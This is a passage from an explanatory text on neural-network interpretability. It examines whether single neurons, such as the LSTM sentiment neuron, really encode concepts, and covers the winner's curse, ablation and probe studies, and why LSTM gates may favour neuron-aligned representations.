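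The translation study provides a different kind of evidence that its results were not due to luck. The English–Arabic tense neuron had counterparts in the other translation networks, which were trained separately. In each network, the neuron that correlated most strongly with it was among the five best predictors of tense, and in 9 of 15 networks that neuron was the best predictor. If the original neuron had tracked tense only by accident, we would not expect to find similar neurons in the other networks.

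### The winner's curse

Selection can distort the results even when the neurons carry real information. A neuron's measured score is its true accuracy plus some random error. The top scorer is likely to be a good neuron, but its error is also likely to be positive, so its score is too high on average. This effect is known as the winner's curse.

For example, suppose the true accuracies of our 4,096 neurons average 52 percent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Scoring each neuron on 2,000 reviews adds an error of about 1.1 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.1²), or about 2.3 points, and the top scorer reaches about 52 + 3.6 × 2.3, or just over 60 percent. Only part of that lead is real. On average, the real share is

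2² / (2² + 1.1²) ≈ 0.76,

so the winner's true accuracy is about 58 percent.

A researcher can remove this exaggeration by testing the chosen neuron on reviews that weren't used to choose it. Its expected score is then its true accuracy of 58 percent, and with enough reviews the measured score will be very close to that. But the average neuron's accuracy is still 52 percent, and the researcher can't learn this from more tests of the chosen neuron alone.

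The same applies to the sentiment neuron. Its 92.30 percent is a test score, and the standard error of such a score would be 0.6 points even with only 2,000 reviews, so we can trust it as a description of that neuron on film reviews. We can't infer from it how well the other 4,095 neurons predict anything, or how many other concepts have a neuron this good. We would have to test a random sample to learn about the other neurons. For other concepts, we would have to write a list in advance, search for a neuron for each one, and report the failures too.

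In the early studies, David Bau's group included random units in its test on defective pictures, and Anthony Bau's group reported its weaker results for number and gender along with its stronger ones for tense. But three grammatical properties are far too few to estimate how often the method works.

The winner's curse can also affect measurements of steering if researchers use the same data to tune an intervention and to report how well it works. Anthony Bau and colleagues describe their steering procedure only for the development set, the sentences set aside for tuning, and do not say whether the final percentages come from different sentences. Any exaggeration is probably small. The 67 percent success rate for changing past to present was measured on 1,225 verbs, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Even if the team had picked the best of 20 equally good values, and the errors had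 been independent, the result would be about 2.5 points too high.

A more recent study, *H-Neurons*, included the effect of the intervention in the search. It describes tuning the strength of the L1 penalty to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. This is a sensible way to find neurons that are useful to suppress, but because the trivia score guided the search, the researchers need other questions to test independently whether suppressing them helps.

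### How rare were such neurons?

Two studies of LSTMs give a better idea of what a typical neuron looks like. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They then coloured the text by the value of one memory cell at a time and looked for patterns.

One cell tracked the length of a line, starting at a high value and falling slowly until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one rose with the depth of indentation in the code. A quotation cell kept its value through a passage of about 230 characters, although training could pass error signals back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first learned from shorter quotations and then generalised.

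These were selected examples, and the study does not report how many cells showed such patterns. Karpathy informally estimated at the time that about 5 percent did, judging by eye, while a large portion of the cells did nothing he could interpret. Some of those other cells may have followed patterns that nobody thought to look for, and some of the 5 percent may have done more than their colours suggested. The team also did not change any of the cells, so the estimate covers how many neurons were interpretable, not how many could steer the network.

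Counts in the translation networks support the same conclusion. Anthony Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that detect whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets, and in 13 of 15 networks one neuron did clearly better than the others. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged words that are actually inside such marks with the share of words inside them that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. In those 13 networks, the best neuron scored between 0.54 and 0.76, and the runner-up between 0.25 and 0.44. In the other two, the best neuron scored less than 0.4 and was barely ahead of the second. So even for a simple property, a network usually had one good neuron out of 500, and sometimes had none.

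Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, carried out the most complete search. Their network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They wanted to know how the network makes a verb agree with its subject when another noun comes between them, as in "The boy near the cars greets the guy". They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked each time whether the network still preferred the correct verb form.

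Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently reduced the network's accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

| Start of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
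| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural, and unit 988 when it is singular. The losses on the hard sentences are between 33 and 44 points. Each type of sentence had 600 examples, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, and chance is unlikely to produce an apparent loss of more than about 7 or 8 points for any of 1,300 harmless units. Lakretz and colleagues also repeated their key findings in networks trained from different random starting points and with different settings, so units like these, though rare at 2 in 1,300, were not an accident of one training run.

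The team also found how the two units work. When a singular subject appears, the gates of unit 988 clear its old value and let the new information in. They then keep the value almost unchanged until the verb, so a noun like "cars" cannot overwrite it. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. A third unit, number 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, and its unusually strong connections to the gates of the other two help hold their values in place. The output weights of units 776 and 988 push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. One might therefore expect that overwriting these units could change the verb, although Lakretz's team only switched units off.

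On easy sentences, where the verb closely follows the subject, removing any single unit did little harm. The researchers found ten further units that track the grammatical number of the most recent noun. Switching off all ten together hurt performance on easy sentences significantly more than switching off random sets of ten. Many units can therefore keep track of the subject's number over a short distance, but only two reliably retain it when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

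*Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of this research, points out that the network also has too few long-distance units to keep track of several nested subjects at once. In "The boy that the girls near the car greet smiles", these units are already tracking "boy", which has to agree with "smiles". For "greet", the network has to rely on its short-range units, where the nearby noun "car" can cause an error. The network therefore makes more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is much further from its subject.

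## Was the concept stored only in the chosen neuron?

Neurons other than the sentiment neuron also carried much of the review model's sentiment information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment neuron from a sentiment classifier's inputs, and the classifier did almost as well with the remaining 4,095 neurons. This result doesn't tell us whether steering worked, because they never changed the neuron inside the running network.

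### Sufficient and necessary neurons

A neuron is sufficient for a concept if a probe trained on that neuron alone predicts the concept about as well as a probe trained on all the neurons. It is necessary if a probe trained on every neuron except that one does clearly worse.

Suppose two neurons always hold the same sentiment score. Either one is sufficient, and neither is necessary, because the other can replace it. If instead one neuron scores the first half of a review, another scores the second half, and the overall sentiment is their sum, then both neurons are necessary and neither is sufficient, because each covers only half of the review.

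Radford and colleagues based their claim about a single scalar on the gap of 0.58 points between their neuron and all 4,096. That comparison shows that the neuron was nearly sufficient but not that it was necessary, since a network with ten exact copies of it would have produced the same gap.

### Deleting the neuron from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest ran the missing comparison on the network OpenAI had released. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the network's final state after each review, using all the neurons, all except the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone. The reviews came from four collections. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and MR contain short texts from film reviews, CR short product reviews, and IMDB full-length film reviews. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications.

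| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three collections and raised it by 0.11 points on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest take the SST result as a sign that the neuron can interfere with the classifier, but the evidence for this is weak. The SST percentages all correspond to whole numbers of sentences in the standard test set of 1,821, where a gain of 0.11 points means two more sentences classified correctly.

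The neuron alone made about 11 percent more mistakes than the full set of neurons on the long IMDB reviews, and 39 percent more on SST. The 2017 claim about a single scalar therefore holds up best on IMDB, which Radford's team used to support it. On short texts, the other neurons add information that the sentiment neuron lacks.

Donnelly and Roegiest also deleted each neuron in turn, retraining the classifier each time. The best accuracy on SST was 92.15 percent, after they deleted a neuron that did only slightly better than chance by itself. The classifier got seven more sentences right than it did with all the neurons. This gain is probably another case of the winner's curse, because it is the best of 4,096 attempts.

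Deleting neurons one at a time also cannot reveal a concept that two neurons both store, because the network can still use the one that remains. Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding such groups by deletion would require testing every combination of neurons. A set of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

### A hundred random neurons

Donnelly and Roegiest trained classifiers on single neurons and found that some other neurons predicted sentiment about as well as the sentiment neuron, though many predicted it poorly. An L1 penalty would tend to hide these other good predictors.

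They then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained a classifier on each set. The accuracies on SST roughly followed a bell curve, and the sentiment neuron's 88.52 percent fell in the lower tail, so most of the random sets beat it. Each set had only a 2.4 percent chance of including the sentiment neuron, so about 24 of the 1,000 would have contained it.

A hundred mediocre neurons can do this well because their errors partly cancel. Suppose each neuron's activation averages +μ on positive reviews and −μ on negative ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1 that is independent from neuron to neuron. A single neuron then classifies a share Φ(μ) of the reviews correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding up n neurons multiplies the signal by n but the noise only by √n, so the accuracy becomes

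Φ(μ√n).

An accuracy of 88.5 percent requires μ√n to be about 1.2. With 100 neurons, μ is then 0.12, and each neuron alone would be right only 55 percent of the time. The errors of real neurons are correlated, so the individual neurons would have to be somewhat more accurate than that.

The results from the random sets also show that the network spread sentiment information widely. If only ten neurons had carried any, about 78 percent of the sets would have contained none of them and scored near chance. Most sets instead beat the sentiment neuron, so a great many other neurons must have carried weak sentiment signals alongside that neuron's very strong one.

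A classifier can add up weak signals from a hundred neurons, but an experimenter who overwrites one of those neurons changes only a small part of the total and so gains little control. The sentiment neuron could therefore be unusually useful for steering even though the network had plenty of sentiment information elsewhere.

### One word at the end of a review

Donnelly and Roegiest suspected that the network's final state depended too much on the last words it read. To test this, they added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review, regardless of its sentiment, and measured the accuracy of the classifier that used all 4,096 neurons.

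| Collection | Unaltered | With "Wonderful" | With "Terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one word added | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 |
| MR, one word added | 87.52 | 57.22 | 59.52 |
| CR, one word added | 91.38 | 77.06 | 48.01 |
| IMDB, one word added | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 |
| IMDB, ten words added | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 |

About half the sentences in SST are positive, so a classifier that called everything positive would score about 50 percent. Adding "Wonderful" brought accuracy close to that. A single word barely affected accuracy on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long as the other texts, but ten sentiment words lowered it as much as one word did on short texts.

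Averaging each neuron's activation over the whole review almost removed the problem. A classifier trained on these averages scored 88.03 percent on unaltered SST sentences and about 89 percent with either word added. The extra word changes the average little because it is only a small part of the text. If ten characters were added to a 100-character sentence, they would contribute about 9 percent of the average.

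This test used all the neurons, so we can't attribute the failure to the sentiment neuron in particular. The classifier failed even though many neurons carried sentiment, which suggests that many of them change together when the tone changes. Radford and colleagues had already described their neuron as an estimate of "the local sentiment" and suspected that the model gave most weight to the last few sentences of long reviews.

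The current tone is more useful for predicting the next character than an overall judgment of the review. "Sentiment" therefore slightly overstates what these neurons represent at the end of a text. In steering, though, the experimenter wants to control the current tone.

### A neuron deleted from the classifier is still in the network

The deletion test is limited because the network had already read each review with the sentiment neuron intact. Donnelly and Roegiest then removed that neuron's column from the table of numbers they gave to the classifier.

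An LSTM computes its gates at each step from the previous outputs of all its neurons, so the sentiment neuron can influence the other 4,095 as the network processes text. Those neurons may carry sentiment because they compute it from the text independently or because they receive it from the sentiment neuron. If they receive it from the sentiment neuron, ablating that neuron while the network processes text would also remove much of the sentiment from the others, and the neuron would be necessary.

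To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher could hold the neuron at its average value at every step while the network reads the reviews, then train a classifier on the remaining neurons. If accuracy stayed near 92 percent, the remaining neurons could encode sentiment without information from the sentiment neuron. Lakretz's team found two units for verb agreement that show an LSTM can contain neurons that are necessary in this stronger sense.

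If the other neurons depend on the sentiment neuron for sentiment, overwriting it changes them too, and the whole network shifts towards the new tone. If they compute sentiment independently, they can continue to represent the old tone and partly counteract the change. That could help explain why OpenAI's negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences, although randomness in text generation could also produce them.

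So deleting the neuron from a classifier neither confirms nor undermines the steering result.

### Do selective neurons matter to the network?

Donnelly and Roegiest were partly following Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who had questioned whether easily interpreted neurons are especially important. They ablated units inside running networks, which were image classifiers in this case. For each unit, they computed a selectivity index,

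(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, while a unit that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. If more selective units were more important, removing them should have done more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

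The index can miss informative units, because a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. The team therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and got similar results.

They also found that networks which generalise well depend less on individual units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs, with different starting points and learning rates. As they removed more units, the five networks that did best on new pictures lost less accuracy than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise randomly assigned labels were even more fragile. Given this evidence, it is unsurprising that a well-trained network can lose one neuron and still perform well.

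Morcos and colleagues list the sentiment neuron among the selective units that earlier researchers had highlighted, and warn that studying such units may be misleading. But their experiments measured selectivity for the classes an image classifier has to tell apart. They say the results may not apply to units selective for other features, such as sentiment in a network trained only to predict text.

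Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that overall accuracy hides the damage from removing a unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

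Both results follow from how overall accuracy is calculated. Each class had the same number of test pictures, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

Zhou and colleagues agree with Morcos's team that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. But they found that removing more selective units did more harm to the worst-affected class. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

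Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes introduces a selection effect, because some class will usually lose a few points by chance. Zhou's team controlled for this well by also removing random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activation vector at random, set one coordinate of the rotated vector to zero, and rotated it back. The worst-hit class lost less than it did when they removed real units, so chance alone does not explain the damage, and individual units did specialise more than arbitrary directions.

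Zhou and colleagues could also partly predict which class would lose most when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier to predict this from how well the unit matched various visual concepts. On units from two networks that were not used to train it, the classifier was right 38.67 percent of the time.

Even so, a class usually depended on several units. The team removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered that accuracy by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect. So the information about what a bedroom looks like was spread unevenly across the network's units rather than stored in just one.

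Training also affects how concentrated such knowledge is. Zhou's team trained a version of the network with dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in the last convolutional layer at a time. Removing any one of these units afterwards harmed performance on individual classes much less than it did without dropout. Because any unit may be switched off during training, dropout favors keeping information in several places.

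For a steering experiment, the effect on the chosen concept matters more than the effect on overall performance. A character-level review model mostly predicts spelling and grammar, so removing its sentiment neuron might hardly change its average prediction error but still noticeably change the tone of the reviews it writes. A small increase in average error would therefore be poor evidence that the neuron was unimportant for sentiment.

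### Some linguistic concepts are more concentrated than others

The number of neurons a network uses also depends on the concept. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on LSTM translation networks and language models. They combined L1 and L2 penalties so that correlated neurons could share the weight. For each property, they counted how many of the top neurons made up 25 percent of the probe's total weight.

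The names of months needed only a couple of neurons, and markers such as the end of a sentence needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. Dalvi and colleagues describe this as a difference between closed categories, which contain a small fixed set of words, and open ones. The exact counts depend on the 25 percent cutoff, but the contrast between months and nouns is large. An experimenter who looked for a month neuron would have a much better chance of a clean result than one who looked for a noun neuron. (Even the month neuron had "presidential" among the ten words that activated it most.)

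Dalvi's team also tested whether the information existed outside the top-ranked neurons, using two methods whose difference matters for any deletion experiment. In the first, they kept the trained probe and set most of its inputs to zero. In the second, they trained a new probe on the remaining neurons. The table shows the accuracy for parts of speech in an English translation encoder, where a probe with all the neurons scored 93.5 percent.

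| Neurons kept | Same probe, other inputs set to zero | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10 percent | 15.8 | 80.6 |

The old probe was almost useless with the bottom neurons because it had learned to rely on other neurons. A new probe recovered most of the accuracy from the same bottom neurons, so they did carry useful information. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained their classifier after deleting the sentiment neuron. If they had set that input to zero without retraining, the neuron would probably have looked far more necessary.

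Giving every English word its most common part of speech is right 91.6 percent of the time, which is better than the new probes did with either group. A probe can therefore reach 80.6 percent by using information that partly identifies the word, without any separate representation of nouns and verbs. The bottom neurons clearly carry information that helps predict the part of speech, but it may be information about individual words.

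### Information in a neuron may go unused

A probe can find a concept in many neurons that the network hardly uses for that purpose. Dalvi and colleagues saw signs of this when they ablated neurons in the translation networks. The neurons most important to the probes for parts of speech and word meaning were not the most important for translation. Translation quality fell more when they removed neurons that had close counterparts in separately trained networks. Removing the 50 neurons with the closest counterparts lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, compared with about half a point for the 50 with the weakest.

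Antverg and Belinkov tested the distinction in multilingual BERT by comparing three ways of ranking its neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second fitted bell curves to the activations and added neurons one by one according to how much they improved predictions. The third, their own, ranked neurons by differences in average activation and needed no probe.

The neurons that best predict a concept are not always the best ones to steer with. The bell-curve ranking was the best at finding small sets of neurons that predicted a property. The ranking by averages was usually worse at prediction than the other two, but in most cases it was the best for changing the model's output. It had produced the 37 percent success rate for Spanish gender, whereas the bell-curve ranking levelled off at 25 percent after 80 neurons.

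How good a ranking looks can also depend on the probe. Antverg and Belinkov found that one type of probe sometimes did better with a deliberately bad selection of neurons than another type did with its own best selection. This matters less for the sentiment experiments, because Donnelly and Roegiest used the same kind of classifier for every set of neurons they compared.

Antverg and Belinkov learned little from ablation about which neurons the model used. They could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in the second layer to zero, and 200 to 300 in the later layers they tested, without increasing the number of wrong words. One likely reason is that the task was easy, since the model could see the word it had to predict and only needed to preserve enough information to reproduce it. A harder task might have required some of the same neurons.

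The evidence that the network uses a neuron to represent sentiment is stronger for the sentiment neuron than for the other 4,095. A probe can read sentiment from the sentiment neuron, and the samples from 2017 suggest that the generator uses that information. Donnelly and Roegiest showed only that a probe can read sentiment from the other neurons. A researcher could test whether the generator also relies on them for sentiment by changing them while the network writes.

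## Why might gates line concepts up with single neurons?

Sentiment information was spread widely through the review model, yet a single neuron predicted sentiment almost as well as all 4,096. Radford and colleagues suspected that this happened because the LSTM's gates act on each neuron separately. Gates make it easier to keep one concept in memory and erase another if the two are on separate neurons. But image classifiers without gates also contain neurons that line up with concepts, so gates can't be the whole explanation.

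### One gate value per neuron

At each step, an LSTM updates its memory and then computes its output. Lakretz and colleagues use the standard equations in their study of verb agreement:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here c is the cell state, or memory, h is the output, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, so (2, 3) ⊙ (1, 0) = (2, 0). The vector g holds new values, between −1 and 1, that the network could add to c. The forget gate f sets how much of each old value to keep, the input gate i sets how much of each new value to add, and the output gate o sets how much of each value in memory to pass to the rest of the network. Each gate has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every neuron.

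The matrices that compute these gate values mix all the neurons, but the gate for neuron 7 then multiplies only neuron 7. If someone rotated the memory, they could adjust the matrices to compensate, but not the coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

Substituting the first equation into itself shows what each neuron remembers:

c_t = i_t ⊙ g_t + f_t ⊙ i_{t−1} ⊙ g_{t−1} + f_t ⊙ f_{t−1} ⊙ i_{t−2} ⊙ g_{t−2} + …

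The memory is a weighted sum of everything written so far, and each neuron has its own weights. A neuron whose forget gate stays at 0.9 keeps about 0.003 percent of a value after 100 characters. At 0.99 it keeps 37 percent, and at 0.999 it keeps 90 percent.

In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018), Levy, Lee and colleagues tested how much of an LSTM's ability comes from this weighting. They removed the simple recurrent network inside the LSTM, so that the new values g depended only on the current input. In most settings, the reduced network did as well as a full LSTM. If the gates account for that much of an LSTM's ability, the coordinates they act on should matter.

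### Keeping one concept and erasing another

Suppose the memory holds two numbers, A for the tone of the review and B for whether the text is inside quotation marks. When the quotation ends, the network should keep A and erase B.

If the two concepts have separate neurons, the memory is (A, B). A forget gate of f = (1, 0) turns it into (A, 0), as required.

Now rotate the memory by 45 degrees, so that both neurons carry a mixture:

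c = ((A + B)/√2, (A − B)/√2).

The two coordinates still hold all the information. The rest of the network can recover A by adding them and dividing by √2, and B by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2. But the same gate, f = (1, 0), now leaves ((A + B)/√2, 0). From this, these calculations give (A + B)/2 for both A and B. With A = −1 and B = 1, both results are zero, so the network has lost the negative tone entirely.

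Other gate values don't solve the problem. With a forget gate of (f₁, f₂), the reading for A becomes

½(f₁ + f₂)A + ½(f₁ − f₂)B.

The network can recover A exactly for every value of B only if f₁ + f₂ = 2. Neither gate can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, which also preserves B in full. Erasing B from the rotated memory would require replacing each coordinate with the average of the two, but the gates can only multiply each coordinate separately.

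*RotLSTM* (2021) describes an LSTM with an extra gate that rotates pairs of memory coordinates by learned angles. On most of the bAbI tasks, a set of simple reading-comprehension exercises, the modified network needed fewer passes through the training data to match or beat an ordinary LSTM. On two tasks, its accuracy was roughly 20 percent higher. This suggests that an ordinary LSTM can't always imitate rotations easily. Adding rotations did not bring the same benefit to a simpler gated network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), and GRU models did better than both kinds of LSTM on most tasks.

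Verb agreement illustrates this more directly, because the network has to protect the subject's number from any nouns that follow. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from the memory when the subject appeared. They left out the two units whose removal had damaged long-distance agreement, then applied the probe at later words. All the test sentences had a second noun of the opposite number, as in "The boy near the cars greets the guy".

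The probe worked for several words, so many other units also carried the subject's number. Around the second noun, its score fell to almost zero, while guessing would give 0.5. The probe was almost always wrong there because the other units now carried the number of "cars". Probes that used either of the two long-distance units kept working.

In this network, information that could be overwritten was spread over many units, while information that needed protection sat in two units with suitable gates. We would expect this from the gate argument. But the researchers searched by removing one unit at a time, so they could have missed protected information that was spread out.

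### Why gates don't force alignment

An LSTM can erase B from a mixed memory by writing a correction. If both forget gates stay open, the network can add −B/√2 to the first neuron and B/√2 to the second. The memory becomes (A/√2, A/√2), so the network reads A correctly and B as zero.

This requires an accurate estimate of B at the moment of erasing it. The correction depends on the previous output h, where the output gate may have hidden part of the memory and tanh has compressed it. If the estimate is a tenth too low, a tenth of B remains. Closing a forget gate is more reliable because it erases whatever the neuron holds, without needing an estimate. Gates therefore make separate neurons convenient but not necessary.

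Separating concepts also makes no difference to the forget gate if the network needs them for equally long. If f₁ = f₂ = f, the readings for A and B become fA and fB however the memory is rotated. In a product review, both the tone and the type of product matter until the end, so a forget gate could treat neurons that mix the two exactly as it would treat separate ones. Separating them might still help if the network used them at different moments, because the output gate also works neuron by neuron.

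The gate argument is therefore about how long information lasts and when the network uses it, not directly about meaning. It suggests that the network would store sentiment and quotation marks in different neurons, but it does not predict a neuron that stores only sentiment.

Renumbering an LSTM's neurons or reversing a neuron's sign never changes what the network can do. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), a network can store −A instead of A, reverse the weights leading into and out of that neuron, and behave identically. A retrained network should therefore have its sentiment neuron at a different position, with positive reviews giving low values about half the time.

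Like the gates, an LSTM's tanh function acts on each memory value separately, and the compression it applies is enough on its own to create a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures how activations are distributed around the directions that a network's design favours. It reports that activation functions such as tanh directly produce privileged bases and that representations tend to line up with them. These favoured directions are not always the axes of individual neurons.

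### How close does a random direction come to an axis?

To judge whether a concept is unusually well aligned with an axis, we need to know how close a random direction would come to its nearest axis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes a standard way to draw a random direction, which is to take an independent value from a bell curve for each coordinate and then rescale the vector to length 1.

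A typical coordinate of a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions is about 1/√4,096 = 1/64 in size. The cosine between the vector and an axis is the coordinate on that axis, so most cosines are around 0.016, where 1 would mean perfect alignment. The largest of 4,096 bell-curve values, ignoring signs, is usually about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so the nearest axis has a cosine of about 3.8/64, or 0.06. The probability that any axis has a cosine of 0.2 or more is less than one in 10³⁰.

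We can turn this into an accuracy with a simple model. Suppose the noise in each neuron is independent and equally large, and positive and negative reviews differ along a direction v of length 1. If a classifier that uses all the neurons is right with probability Φ(s), then one that uses only neuron i is right with probability Φ(s|vᵢ|).

Donnelly and Roegiest measured 92.28 percent accuracy on IMDB with all the neurons, which gives s ≈ 1.42. If v were random, the best neuron would score about Φ(0.06 × 1.42), or 53 percent. The sentiment neuron scored 91.46 percent on the same reviews, which would require a cosine of 0.96 in this model.

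A random direction is a poor explanation for the gap between 53 and 91 percent, but the cosine of 0.96 is much less certain. If it were right, the other 4,095 neurons together would have a cosine of only about 0.27 with the sentiment direction and would score about 65 percent. Donnelly and Roegiest found that they scored 91.77 percent, so the assumption of independent noise must be badly wrong, and many neurons must share much of the same information.

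A single neuron's accuracy in predicting a concept is weaker evidence that the concept lines up with that neuron when other neurons carry the same information. If ten neurons always have identical activations and all track sentiment, each one predicts sentiment as well as the ten together. But the sentiment direction, measured as the average difference in activations between positive and negative reviews, is spread evenly over all ten, so its cosine with each neuron's axis is only 1/√10, or about 0.32.

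Unequal variances can create the opposite error. Suppose sentiment shifts every neuron by the same small fraction of its usual spread, but one neuron's activation varies 64 times as widely as the others'. The difference between positive and negative reviews then has a cosine of 0.71 with that neuron's axis, even though the neuron predicts sentiment no better than any other. Rescaling the neurons to equal variance removes this effect. The effect also doesn't change accuracy with a single threshold, because the threshold can be rescaled along with the neuron's activation.

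One dominant neuron is good evidence that sentiment did not lie in a random direction. To determine how closely that direction aligned with the neuron's axis, a researcher would also have to measure the neurons' variances and correlations.

### The same concepts in retrained networks

The alignment reappeared when others trained the network again, which suggests it was not an accident of one training run. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version of the review model and again found one neuron that strongly predicted sentiment. NVIDIA had also reproduced the model and found such a neuron. In both reproductions, the neuron's polarity was the reverse of the original's, which is unsurprising because nothing in an LSTM favors either sign.

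Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the neuron is an artefact of the architecture. They found it using either the network's final state or its average state over a review, although more neurons had large weights in the classifier when they used averages. The retrained networks also had such a neuron, so it is unlikely to be an accident. But because those networks copied the original design, we can't tell from them whether the gates, the training text or the training method produced it.

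The translation networks varied more. For each target language, Anthony Bau and colleagues trained three networks on different sets of 500,000 sentences. The table lists how strongly the best-matching neurons correlated with the English–Arabic tense neuron, and how well the best parenthesis neurons performed.

| Target language | Correlations with the English–Arabic tense neuron | F1 scores of the best parenthesis neurons |
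|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.66, 0.57 | 0.38, 0.63, 0.59 |
| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 | 0.59, 0.72, 0.57 |
| French | −0.69, −0.58, −0.48 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.37 |
| Russian | −0.50, −0.39, −0.29 | 0.64, 0.71, 0.65 |
| Chinese | −0.51, −0.30, −0.18 | 0.58, 0.76, 0.54 |
| English (copying) | −0.33, −0.19, −0.03 | not reported |

The correlations run from strongest to weakest, so they don't match the F1 scores network by network.

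If the second network had 500 uncorrelated neurons, and the information it shared with the tense neuron lay in a random direction, the best match would have a correlation of at most about 0.14 in magnitude. The best matches in all 14 of the other translation networks exceed this limit, though the weakest Chinese and Spanish ones do only narrowly. Correlations among the neurons would raise the limit. Even the strongest match, at −0.69, is far from an exact copy.

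An LSTM should work equally well whether the correlation is positive or negative, yet the sign is the same in all the networks for any one language. If each sign were an independent coin toss, this would happen once in 4,096 times. The reason for this isn't obvious, but the pattern does not affect the size of the correlations.

The parenthesis neurons also turned up in a search that used no labels. Bau and colleagues ranked each network's 500 neurons by how strongly they correlated with any neuron in another network. In the 13 networks with a clear parenthesis neuron, that neuron ranked between 4th and 37th. In the other two, the best candidates ranked 119th and 140th. Good parenthesis detectors were therefore among the neurons that correlated most strongly across separately trained networks.

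Position in the sentence was even more concentrated. In one English–Spanish network, a word's position explained 92 percent of one neuron's variance and 88 percent of another's. This would fit the gate argument, since an encoder has to carry a running count through the whole sentence. But position is also a very simple property, and Anthony Bau and colleagues say that is why it needs so few neurons.

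Another comparison limits how much we can conclude from these matches. The team also looked for directions that two networks shared, using a method that could combine any number of neurons. Removing the top five directions lowered the translation score by about 15 BLEU points, similar to the drop from removing the 50 best-matched neurons. The information that mattered most to translation evidently did not line up neatly with single neurons. Many of the top directions identified specific words, while several of the best-matched neurons tracked position.

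### Image classifiers without gates

Four years before the sentiment neuron, researchers had claimed that individual neurons were nothing special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in two kinds of image classifier. One read handwritten digits, and the other was AlexNet, an early convolutional network for photographs. (Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the sentiment paper, was among them.)

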